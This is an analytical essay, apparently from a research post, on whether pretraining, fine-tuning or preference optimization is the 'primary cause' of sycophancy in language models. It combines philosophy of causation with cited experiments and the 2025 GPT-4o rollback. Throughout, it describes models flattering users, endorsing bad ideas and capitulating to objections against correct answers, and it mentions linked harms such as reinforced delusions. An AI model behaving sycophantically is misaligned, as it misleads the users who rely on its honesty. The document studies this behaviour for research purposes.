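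The framing effect varies with the base model, loss aversion varies with the instruction data, and a strong information bias appears only in T5 fine-tuned on Flan. If sycophancy is several behaviors, as the surveys and tests suggest, we have no reason to expect them all to depend on the same stage.

It's also unclear how much of the base models' share is due to pretraining data. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size, and OLMo was trained to predict the next token while T5 was trained to fill in missing passages. "Pretraining" here therefore covers everything that distinguishes the two models. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, describes the same difficulty in agriculture, where observing that two varieties of a crop differ doesn't identify the measurable genetic factors responsible. LoRA might also increase the base models' share, because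 it limits how much fine-tuning can change.

Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this by testing six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Grouping by base model again gave the higher silhouette score, 0.096 against 0.014, which makes LoRA a less likely explanation. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible grouping would come up by chance one time in ten.

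### What makes models differ and what makes them biased

Even a perfect grouping by base model would explain only why the models differ from one another, not why any of them is biased. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored −0.03 before any instruction tuning and 0.50 in its official fine-tuned version. OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Leaving out fine-tuning would have removed nearly all of the bias from both, so fine-tuning accounts for almost all of it when measured as an attributable fraction. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, the OLMo models' scores stayed negative and the T5 models' scores stayed positive, so the direction of the bias depended on the base model even though its presence depended on fine-tuning.

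Itzhak and colleagues reconcile these facts by supposing that pretraining creates a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. They may well be right, but this is an assumption of their causal diagram, and swapping the datasets doesn't test it. A base model could determine the outcome of fine-tuning without already containing the bias, for example by being more susceptible to acquiring it.

Comparing models can also understate a stage's effect. If every pretraining corpus taught deference to the same degree and later training never changed it, pretraining would be the source of all the deference. But the finished models would all be equally deferential, so there would be no differences between them for the base models to explain.

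The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic case against inferring causes from such comparisons. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) responded to attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. Those attempts used analysis of variance, the statistical method behind the percentages for the 12 models above. As *Diversity and its causes* explains, Lewontin objected that the division depends on which genotypes and environments are in the sample and how common each one is. The result describes a particular population at a particular time and can change even if genes and environments work exactly as before.

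It is easy to reproduce the problem with invented models. Suppose that pretraining on corpus 2 instead of corpus 1 always raises the sycophancy rate by 30 points, and that fine-tuning on dataset B instead of dataset A always raises it by 10:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Corpus 2 | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Among the four models trained with A or B, the corpus accounts for 15²/(15² + 5²), or 90 percent, of the variation. A researcher who chose A and C instead would get 50 percent, and one who compared two samples of corpus 1 would get zero. Regardless of the comparison chosen, changing from corpus 1 to corpus 2 adds 30 points, which is the number a developer needs and can't get from the percentage of variation alone.

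Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts the common view that it makes no sense to single out either genes or environment for credit in an individual case. Across a population, one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation, but Northcott argues that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the strength of causes even in a population. In training, base models could explain most of the differences among 12 assistants, but the claim that most of one assistant's bias comes from its base model has no clear meaning until someone says what would replace the base model.

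The choice of sample also helps explain an apparent conflict with Huang and Cai, who found that models trained from the same base yield on different questions. Their models' shared base could not account for any differences between them. Itzhak and colleagues compared two very different bases, which could account for much of the difference between their models.

The two teams also looked at different levels of detail. Itzhak and colleagues averaged up to 1,000 test cases into one score for each bias. When they kept separate scores for individual scenarios, about 6,000 for each model, grouping the models by base still worked better than grouping them by instruction data, but by less (silhouettes of 0.066 and 0.034). Huang and Cai measured how strongly an opposing opinion affected a model on single questions, and first removed whatever the model's answers without pressure could predict. Those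 answers accounted for a median of 71 percent of the variation in this effect between moral questions, and 45 percent between factual claims. Related models may share some of what was removed. Yao and colleagues found that finished models closely resemble their bases in the ranking of which speakers sway them most. A model can inherit its general tendencies from pretraining while later training determines the particular questions on which it gives in.

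### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Because retraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues estimate a stage's effect from the record of the original training run. Let θₜ be the model's parameters before step t, and γ a measure of its behavior, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. Skipping the update at step t would have left the parameters different by w = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ. Later updates would then have differed as well, because the gradient depends on the parameters. To a first approximation, and leaving out momentum and weight decay, each later step k turns the difference w into

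(I − ηₖHₖ) w,

where ηₖ is the learning rate and Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes when the parameters do. After the last step, the effect on behavior is approximately the gradient of γ multiplied by the remaining difference. For a whole stage, Zhang and colleagues add up the estimates for its steps.

The matrices Hₖ give the method one advantage over comparing checkpoints, because they can account for how later training would have reacted to the missing updates. For example, DPO might have restored part of the sycophancy that a developer avoided by skipping SFT. But the method can be wrong about the effect of skipping several stages together. Suppose a behavior has strength a × b, where one stage raises a from 0 to 1 and another raises b from 0 to 1. The finished model has strength 1. The gradient with respect to a is b = 1, so the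 estimated effect of the first stage is 1, and the same holds for the second. Both estimates are correct, since skipping either stage would reduce the behavior to zero. But the method also predicts that skipping both would reduce it by 2, when it can only fall by 1.

The estimates therefore count the interaction twice, once in each stage, and the developer could not tell this from the estimates alone. The developer could fix this with one more training run, by estimating the effect of the second stage on a model trained without the first. Here that effect would be 0 instead of 1, and the difference is the interaction.

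The tests so far have also used systems very different from chat assistants. In the most relevant test, Zhang and colleagues divided the training of a comment classifier into ten parts and estimated how much each part taught it to rely on mentions of race, gender or religion when judging toxicity. Retraining without the three parts with the largest positive estimates reduced this reliance, and retraining without the two parts with negative estimates increased it. So the method can find influential parts of training, at least in a small system. It did less well when the researchers planted corrupted images evenly across all the batches of an image classifier's training data, which made the batches much alike. Conversations that teach a model to yield may be spread just as thinly through a pretraining corpus.

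The method also has practical obstacles. It requires gradients recorded during training, which public checkpoints don't include. Zhang and colleagues derived it for stochastic gradient descent, but language model developers usually use Adam or a similar optimizer. The largest language model in the running-time benchmarks had 410 million parameters, and fine-tuning adjusted fewer than 800,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work for large models.

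### A crossed experiment

The most informative experiment would vary the data at every stage and train every combination. Two versions each of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization give eight combinations, and training each with three seeds would produce 24 finished models. This would take fewer than 24 pretraining or fine-tuning runs, because each base model can be reused for both versions of fine-tuning, and each fine-tuned model for both versions of preference optimization.

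Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 hours of H100 time for each 6.9-billion-parameter model they pretrained, or about 36 hours per billion tokens. At that rate, and with later stages the size of theirs, the experiment would cost roughly:

| Stage | Number of runs | Tokens per run | H100 hours for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, including mid-training | 6 | 550 billion | 120,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 4 billion | 1,700 |
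| Preference optimization | 24 | about 0.5 billion | 600 |

The last row assumes that preference responses are about as long as SFT conversations. It also adds a third to the compute per token, because DPO has to run every response through the frozen starting copy of the model too. The six pretraining runs account for 98 percent of the compute used by all 42 runs. The other 36 together use about an eighth as much compute as pretraining one model.

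A research group without 120,000 GPU hours could start from one public base model and vary only the mid-training data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* used 10 billion tokens of mid-training for its edited versions of Olmo 3, and a full run of 100 billion showed the same effect. Six such runs would take about 2,200 GPU hours at the scale of Tice and colleagues. The whole experiment would then take about 4,500, less than a quarter of the GPU hours needed to pretrain a single model.

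Changing only the late training data may be enough. When Tice and colleagues added documents about aligned AI only in a final billion tokens after mid-training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when those documents ran through the whole of pretraining. Changing only late data would still miss anything the model can learn only from earlier text. To study those effects, researchers could take the four base models that Tice and colleagues have released, which differ mainly in their training text about AI, and cross them with different SFT and preference data.

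The choice of data matters as much as the number of runs. In mid-training, the two versions could contain the same questions, with answers from assistants that give in more or less readily. In supervised fine-tuning, the two versions could be the replies of Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints to the same prompts, which would also measure leakage. For preference optimization, Blank and colleagues have already found pairs of teachers that produce very different rates of capitulation. Filtering data by appearance misses most of the effect, so the researchers should choose the versions by training small models on them and testing the results.

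Measuring interactions requires repeated seeds. Suppose the sycophancy rate varies by a standard deviation of 3 points between runs that differ only in their seed. The interaction between SFT and preference data is a difference between two differences. With one seed, its standard error would be about 4.2 points, so an interaction of 6 points could easily be noise. With three seeds, the standard error would fall to about 2.4 points, and the same interaction would probably be detectable. The 24 finished models provide less evidence about the effect of pretraining than their number suggests, because they come from only three separate base models for each version of pretraining.

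Finally, the researchers would need to test every finished model for deference, capitulation, opinion agreement and social sycophancy, and keep the results for each question. Each measure would produce a table of eight rates, like the invented one for P, F and D. Anyone could use such a table to calculate the effect of replacing one source, the interactions, or the average attributable fractions, without first agreeing on how to divide the blame. Also testing the fine-tuned models before preference optimization would require no extra training and would show how far ordinary checkpoint comparisons can be trusted.

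## What can "primary cause" mean?

Even if researchers ran the crossed experiment and published every result, they could still disagree about the primary cause of sycophancy. An event usually has many causes, and there are several ways to choose the most important one.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house would have survived if nothing flammable had been nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. Mackie's solution is that the short circuit was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that together were enough for a fire. In symbols, the house burns exactly when

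(A and X) or Y,

where A is the short circuit, X is everything else that the short circuit needed, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start. Mackie calls A an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Rothman's sufficient causes in epidemiology have the same structure.

Every stage of training can be an INUS condition. When Olmo 3 abandons a correct answer after "Are you sure?", A could be the preference for the large Qwen model's responses over the small one's, and X would include the SFT checkpoint that preference optimization started from. We could just as well let A be the SFT data and include the preference pairs in X. Both stages are causes, and Mackie's definition doesn't rank them.

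Some philosophers think there is no basis for calling one cause primary. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis, who called singling one out "invidious discrimination". Hitchcock and Knobe disagree, because people single out causes for a purpose. There are at least six ways to single out a training stage, and they often lead to different stages.

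### Why this version and not the last?

Mackie also points out that a question about causes is incomplete until we know which cases to compare. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" can mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and the answer may be a dose of radiation. It can also mean "Why did he develop it when other men who received the same radiation did not?" Radiation can't be the answer to this second question, because all the men received it. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the *causal field*. Anything that is the same throughout the field is background.

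An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, illustrates the difference. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

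If we compare only versions of GPT-4o, the new reward is a plausible cause, since the previous version was trained without it. But this explanation relies on the assumption that GPT-4o already tended to flatter people and that the main reward had limited this. Comparing two versions can't show where that tendency came from, because whatever they share is treated as background. To find its source, we would have to compare GPT-4o with models that had different pretraining data, fine-tuning data or earlier rewards.

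Even the narrower answer is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI suspected that the changes had caused the behavior in combination, though each had looked beneficial alone. An ablation could have separated their effects, but OpenAI didn't publish one.

We could also ask why OpenAI released this update when it had held back others. Some of its testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company's standard evaluations and user trials looked good, and its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The missing test was therefore a cause of the episode, though it isn't a stage of training.

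In a comparison of assistants, pretraining itself is a background condition because every assistant was pretrained, but the choice of pretraining data can still be a cause.

### First to appear and last to act

"Primary cause" can mean the stage during which a behavior first appears. To find it, researchers test successive checkpoints and look for the earliest one that shows more of the behavior than a suitable control.

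For deference, that stage is pretraining in all the lineages Yao and colleagues tested, although part of the effect may come from a tendency to repeat any option the prompt mentions. Opinion agreement also appears in most of the base models researchers have tested, but OpenAI's older ones showed very little. Capitulation starts at different stages in different models. In the tests by Huang and Cai, K2-Horizon yielded from its earliest available checkpoint, while Apertus yielded little until SFT.

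Coming first doesn't make a cause important. Rothman and Greenland imagine someone whose head injury permanently damages their balance. Years later, they fall on an icy path and break a hip. The injury came long before the ice, but that is no reason to consider it the main cause of the fracture.

People more often make the opposite mistake of treating the last cause to act as the only one. Rothman and Greenland explain that we tend to think of a switch as the unique cause of a light going on because it is usually the last part of the mechanism to act and its effect is immediate. We take the other parts, such as the wiring and the bulb, for granted until one fails. RLHF was the last major stage in training early assistants, which may be one reason researchers were quick to blame it. They also had direct evidence that raters like agreement, so the timing is at most part of the explanation.

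### The largest addition

"Primary" can also refer to the stage that adds the most sycophancy as training proceeds. The scores that Yang and colleagues published are enough to find the largest rise after the base model:

| Test | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion agreement | Mid-training, +24.7 points | RLVR, +11.7 | SFT, +12.7 |
| ELEPHANT (social sycophancy) | Mid-training and SFT together, +35.4 | SFT, +31.0 | SFT, +27.0 |
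| SycEval (rebuttals) | SFT, +28.9 | RLVR, +4.1 | RLVR, +0.6 |

Preference optimization isn't in the table, but Blank and colleagues found that it added 19 points to Olmo 3's capitulation when the user objected without naming another answer. On opinion questions, there is also a strong case for calling pretraining the primary cause, because the base models of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were already about 22 points above the neutral score of 50 percent, and no later stage added as much.

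SFT is clearly the primary cause only for social sycophancy, and even there it is doubtful how much more it contributes than the other stages, because many of the base models' replies were incoherent. For the other behaviors, the primary cause varies by model. Any stage can rank as the primary cause, depending on which test we choose.

A further step would be to divide the final score among the stages in proportion to what each one added. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, asks when such a division makes sense. In classical physics, we can tell whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two add up to the total force.

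The closest thing to this in training is the idealized case of preference optimization with two possible responses, where training adds a fixed amount, Δ/β, to the log-odds of agreement. If Δ/β is 1 and agreement starts at 30 percent, the log-odds rise from −0.85 to 0.15, which raises agreement to 54 percent.

Even here there is no natural way to divide the result, because the shares depend on the starting point. If we measure from log-odds of zero, where the model agrees half the time, earlier training made a negative contribution. If we measure from a model that agrees 1 percent of the time, earlier training contributed 3.75 and preference optimization 1, or 79 and 21 percent of the total. We have to choose a starting point for agreement, whereas forces have an obvious one, because a particle with no force on it doesn't accelerate.

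Real preference optimization isn't this regular either, since its effect on Olmo 3's log-odds of giving in to an objection varied widely with the objection's wording.

### What removing a stage would change

A developer who asks for the primary cause may want to know which stage's removal would reduce sycophancy most. Zhang and colleagues estimate something close to this, which they call a stage's "accountability".

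For most stages, the answer is still unknown. Stopping before DPO would have prevented about 60 percent of Olmo 3's capitulation to bare objections, but hardly any of its capitulation to objections that name a wrong answer. The 2026 studies don't include the matching experiment for SFT, in which researchers would replace the SFT data, repeat the same preference optimization and measure sycophancy. Tice and colleagues replaced pretraining data, but their score mixes sycophancy with other kinds of misalignment.

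Removal can also miss a cause. Mackie discusses two criminals whose boss would have sent other gang members if they had refused to commit a crime. The crime would have happened without them, yet they caused it. In another example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette there. Removing just one of these would not have prevented the fire, and Mackie thinks our ordinary concept of a cause does not clearly settle such cases.

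The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for them in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They give a cause a degree of responsibility of

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

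A model might give in on a certain question whenever at least two of three sources of sycophancy are present: its pretraining data, its SFT data and its preference data. With all three present, replacing any one of them with neutral data changes nothing, so each has an attributable fraction of zero. But the SFT data becomes decisive after one other change, such as making the pretraining data neutral, so k is 1 and the responsibility of the SFT data is 1/2. The same is true of the other two sources.

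These degrees add up to 1.5 here, so they are not shares. Averaging over all orders of removal, as epidemiologists sometimes do, would give each source a third. Adding the sources in training order would assign everything to SFT, because it is the second source and completes the pair. If the preference data had been neutral from the start, pretraining and SFT would each have a responsibility of 1. The third source therefore halves the responsibility of the other two, although their effect on the model is unchanged.

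The measure is useful to a developer because a responsibility of 1/2 means that replacing this source won't change the outcome unless the developer also changes something else. But it counts a new pretraining corpus and a new set of preference pairs as one change each, however much their costs differ. It also requires a yes-or-no outcome and knowledge of what would happen under every combination. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly applied such definitions to small problems, such as two people throwing rocks at a bottle. The crossed experiment would supply these combinations for each test question, but nobody has run it.

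### What makes models differ

Biologists have long had a version of this dispute. A cell needs much more than its genes to produce a trait, but biologists usually cite the genes as the cause and treat the rest of the cell as background. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argues that this choice can reflect a real difference between the causes rather than the biologists' interests.

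Waters bases the distinction on what actually varies. Many genes and proteins affect the color of a fruit fly's eyes, but in some classic experiments, only one gene differed among the flies in a way that affected eye color, so Waters calls that gene the *actual difference maker*. The other factors could have changed the color but did not vary. According to Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, a factor is *the* actual difference maker only if individuals with the same value of that factor have the same trait, and giving everyone the same value would eliminate the differences in the trait. A factor that accounts for only some of the variation is *an* actual difference maker.

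By this standard, both the base model and the instruction data were actual difference makers for cognitive biases in the 12 models that Itzhak and colleagues trained. The random seed was another, because models with the same base and data still differed when their seeds did. The preference data made the difference in capitulation among the students that Blank and colleagues trained from a single SFT checkpoint. In a comparison of 17 models that Yao and colleagues cite, alignment tuning was associated with more sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning were associated with more resistance.

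All of these findings could be correct, because they concern different groups of models. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, bases an objection to Waters on this. He agrees that which causes make the difference within a chosen population is a matter of fact, but the choice of population also determines which causes can vary. A fly that lacked a certain protein might also have had eyes of another color, but the experiment included no such fly. Similarly, a researcher who compares models with the same base has ruled out pretraining as the difference maker before taking any measurements.

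Weber adds that we often want to explain a single case without comparing it to a population. In the experiment that led to the decoding of the genetic code, biologists added artificial RNA made of one repeated building block to the contents of broken-up cells. The RNA didn't vary, so it couldn't be an actual difference maker, but it determined which protein formed. Likewise, if all assistants learned to praise terrible business plans from the same kind of text, that text would explain why one of them praised a particular plan, but it wouldn't explain any differences between assistants.

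### Switches and dimmers

A light switch determines whether a lamp is on, and a dimmer also determines how bright it is. The philosopher James Woodward calls a cause *specific* if, like the dimmer, it has many possible states that lead to many different states of the effect. Waters uses the idea to distinguish DNA from other parts of the cell that also vary. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) applies it to the growth of body parts. The presence of one protein can cause an entire body part to form, but biologists say such a protein merely "permits" the process. An instructive cause has more control over what forms.

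A stage of training might be the primary cause in this sense if it determines which questions a model yields on. Researchers could test this by varying the data for one stage, keeping the other stages the same, and checking whether the finished models yield on different questions.

The closest evidence comes from Huang and Cai, who found that models trained from the same base in different ways tend to yield on different questions. This suggests that later training is highly specific. Which later stage matters most depends on the recipe. For example, it is SFT in the Think versions of Olmo 3 and RLVR in OLMo-2 32B.

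Pretraining may do more than permit sycophancy. We can infer little about the final model's pattern from the base model's, but two base models might still acquire different patterns from the same later training. The studies of sycophancy haven't tested this. In Itzhak and colleagues' work on cognitive biases, models with the same base remained somewhat more alike even when the researchers compared them scenario by scenario.

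Preference data can also work like a dimmer for the overall rate of capitulation. Blank and colleagues produced rates from 0.6 to 38.1 percent by changing the teachers or reversing the preference between them. But the low end of that range required preferring a much weaker model's responses, which made the student less accurate. Weber argues that in biology we should judge specificity only by changes that could normally occur in an organism. The equivalent in training would be to count only changes that a sensible developer might make. If we keep just the runs that preferred the larger teacher, the four pairs of teachers that the researchers tried in both directions gave a narrower but still large range, from 11.9 to 38.1 percent.

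### Causes worth changing

Hitchcock and Knobe think people single out causes to find good places to intervene. A student who failed a test would have done better if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first thought is useful to her.

In an experiment Hitchcock and Knobe discuss, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. Both actions contributed equally, but people rated their agreement that Professor Smith caused the problem at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the assistant. According to Hitchcock and Knobe, people look for something abnormal, which can mean either unusual or against the rules, and imagine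 what would have happened if things had been normal. Others think such answers reflect a wish to blame the professor.

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that what we consider normal affects what we call a cause. In one of their examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, while an international food agency blames the government for not building up reserves. For the same reason, teams within a company may disagree about what caused a model's behavior. People who work on preference data may take the SFT checkpoint as given, while those who work on SFT may take the reward as given.

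This helps explain why people readily suspect preference optimization. Rewarding an assistant for users' approval conflicts with the expectation that it should be honest, whereas training on ordinary web text does not. But looking for something improper can also mislead developers. The preference pairs that made Olmo 3 capitulate contained almost no sycophantic examples, and preferring a larger model's responses to a smaller one's is reasonable. An auditor looking for a broken rule would have missed those pairs, even though changing them is one of the most effective interventions researchers have found.

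A more practical criterion is how much compute it takes to change each stage. At the rates estimated for the crossed experiment, one run of preference optimization takes about 25 hours of GPU time and one pretraining run takes about 20,000. A developer could try about 800 sets of preference data in the GPU time needed to try one new pretraining corpus. If "primary" means easiest to change, preference optimization is by far the primary cause among the three main stages.

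An easy intervention can still be the wrong one if it has little effect. Nobody has shown that different preference data would stop Olmo 3 from giving in to objections that name a wrong answer.

In *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, Wang (2026) criticizes proposals to fund research in proportion to the suffering each disease causes. The usual estimates of that suffering focus on causes close to the illness, so funding based on them would favor biomedical research and neglect distant causes such as social conditions. Similarly, an AI company that always repairs the last training stage might never study its pretraining data, although improving that data could benefit every assistant it later builds on the same base model.

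### Origin and remedy

The best training stage for reducing sycophancy is not necessarily the stage that caused it. Suppose a model gives in to users 40 percent of the time after pretraining and after SFT, and preference optimization lowers the rate to 10 percent. Preference optimization is the remedy in this case, but it did not raise the overall rate. Similarly, a diet can prevent the disability that phenylketonuria, an inherited condition, would otherwise cause.

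Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that a short additional round of fine-tuning reduced Flan-PaLM's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users. The training examples paired claims from public language datasets with invented users who said whether they agreed, and the users' opinions were unrelated to whether the claims were true. The PaLM base models already agreed with users, so this fine-tuning reduced a tendency that had come at least partly from pretraining.

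Newer methods also start from a model that is already sycophantic. Yang and colleagues mention "pinpoint" tuning, which adjusts only selected components of the network, and reinforcement learning on reasoning that takes the model's uncertainty into account. If such a method works, it shows that the behavior can be corrected at that point in training, but not how it arose.

Yang and colleagues reason in the other direction, arguing that a problem that starts early should be fixed early. An early origin alone doesn't justify this, since a later stage might correct the problem more easily. A better argument for starting early is that late corrections may be incomplete. For example, mid-training made SmolLM3 much firmer in mathematics but not in medicine.

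Later training can also undo a correction, as SFT undid much of that one. This is a reason to retest the finished model, whichever stage the remedy targets.

### Users, raters and developers

Yang and colleagues also write that if pretraining and SFT are the main sources of sycophancy, human preferences may be less responsible for it than developers' decisions about training data. This would shift moral blame from the people who use the models to the companies that make them.

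The inference assumes that preference optimization transmits what users want and that the earlier stages transmit what developers decide, but neither is generally true. No person ranked the responses in Olmo 3's preference data, and the developers chose the teacher models. Where people do rank responses, they are often paid crowdworkers following a company's instructions. Developers also choose how to turn the rankings into a reward, how strongly to optimize it and which checkpoint to release. Users' preferences can also enter earlier, through SFT data that other companies' assistants wrote.

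So developers would bear much of the responsibility even if preference optimization had caused all the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable, but it depends much less on their measurements than they suggest.

The hardest case for this view is a model trained directly on users' ratings. Suppose a million users vote, 56 percent of them prefer the more agreeable response, and the company trains the model to be agreeable only because a majority wants it. A single vote would be decisive only if 59,999 other users in the majority switched sides first. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each user in the majority therefore has responsibility 1/60,000. The company's decision to train on the votes has responsibility 1, because the model would not have become agreeable in this way without it.

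Those numbers measure causal responsibility, but blame also depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they believed. A person who clicks a thumbs-up button is reacting to one reply and may not know that the click will be used to train a model. Developers have had published evidence since 2023 that people's preferences can reward sycophancy, so they have good reason to test for it before release.

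We might also apply a proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, which Hitchcock and Knobe mention, to hold responsible whoever could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. Users can help, for example by asking questions without suggesting the answer. But they would have to remember this in every conversation, and "Are you sure?" is a sensible thing to ask an adviser. A developer can change the training data once for everyone.

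Users' preferences still matter. If people didn't enjoy agreement, they would not rate it more highly, and companies would have less to gain from it. But a company that knows its customers like something harmful is responsible for deciding to supply it.

The question also has legal consequences. Yang and colleagues note that sycophancy has been linked to reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, and that such cases have prompted lawsuits against OpenAI. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines whether courts could divide responsibility for a harm by comparing its causes, and finds that "A was a more important cause than B" has multiple meanings. A court may not need to choose among the stages of training when one company ran them all, because that company is responsible for the whole process.

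The choice matters more when different organizations run different stages. Meta pretrained the base model of Tülu 3, and the Allen Institute for AI did the rest of the training. The base model agreed with users on 72 percent of opinion questions and the finished model on 93.5 percent. Meta had no control over the increase. The Allen Institute could have tested the base model before building on it and the finished model before release, so it had a chance to catch both the inherited sycophancy and the increase.
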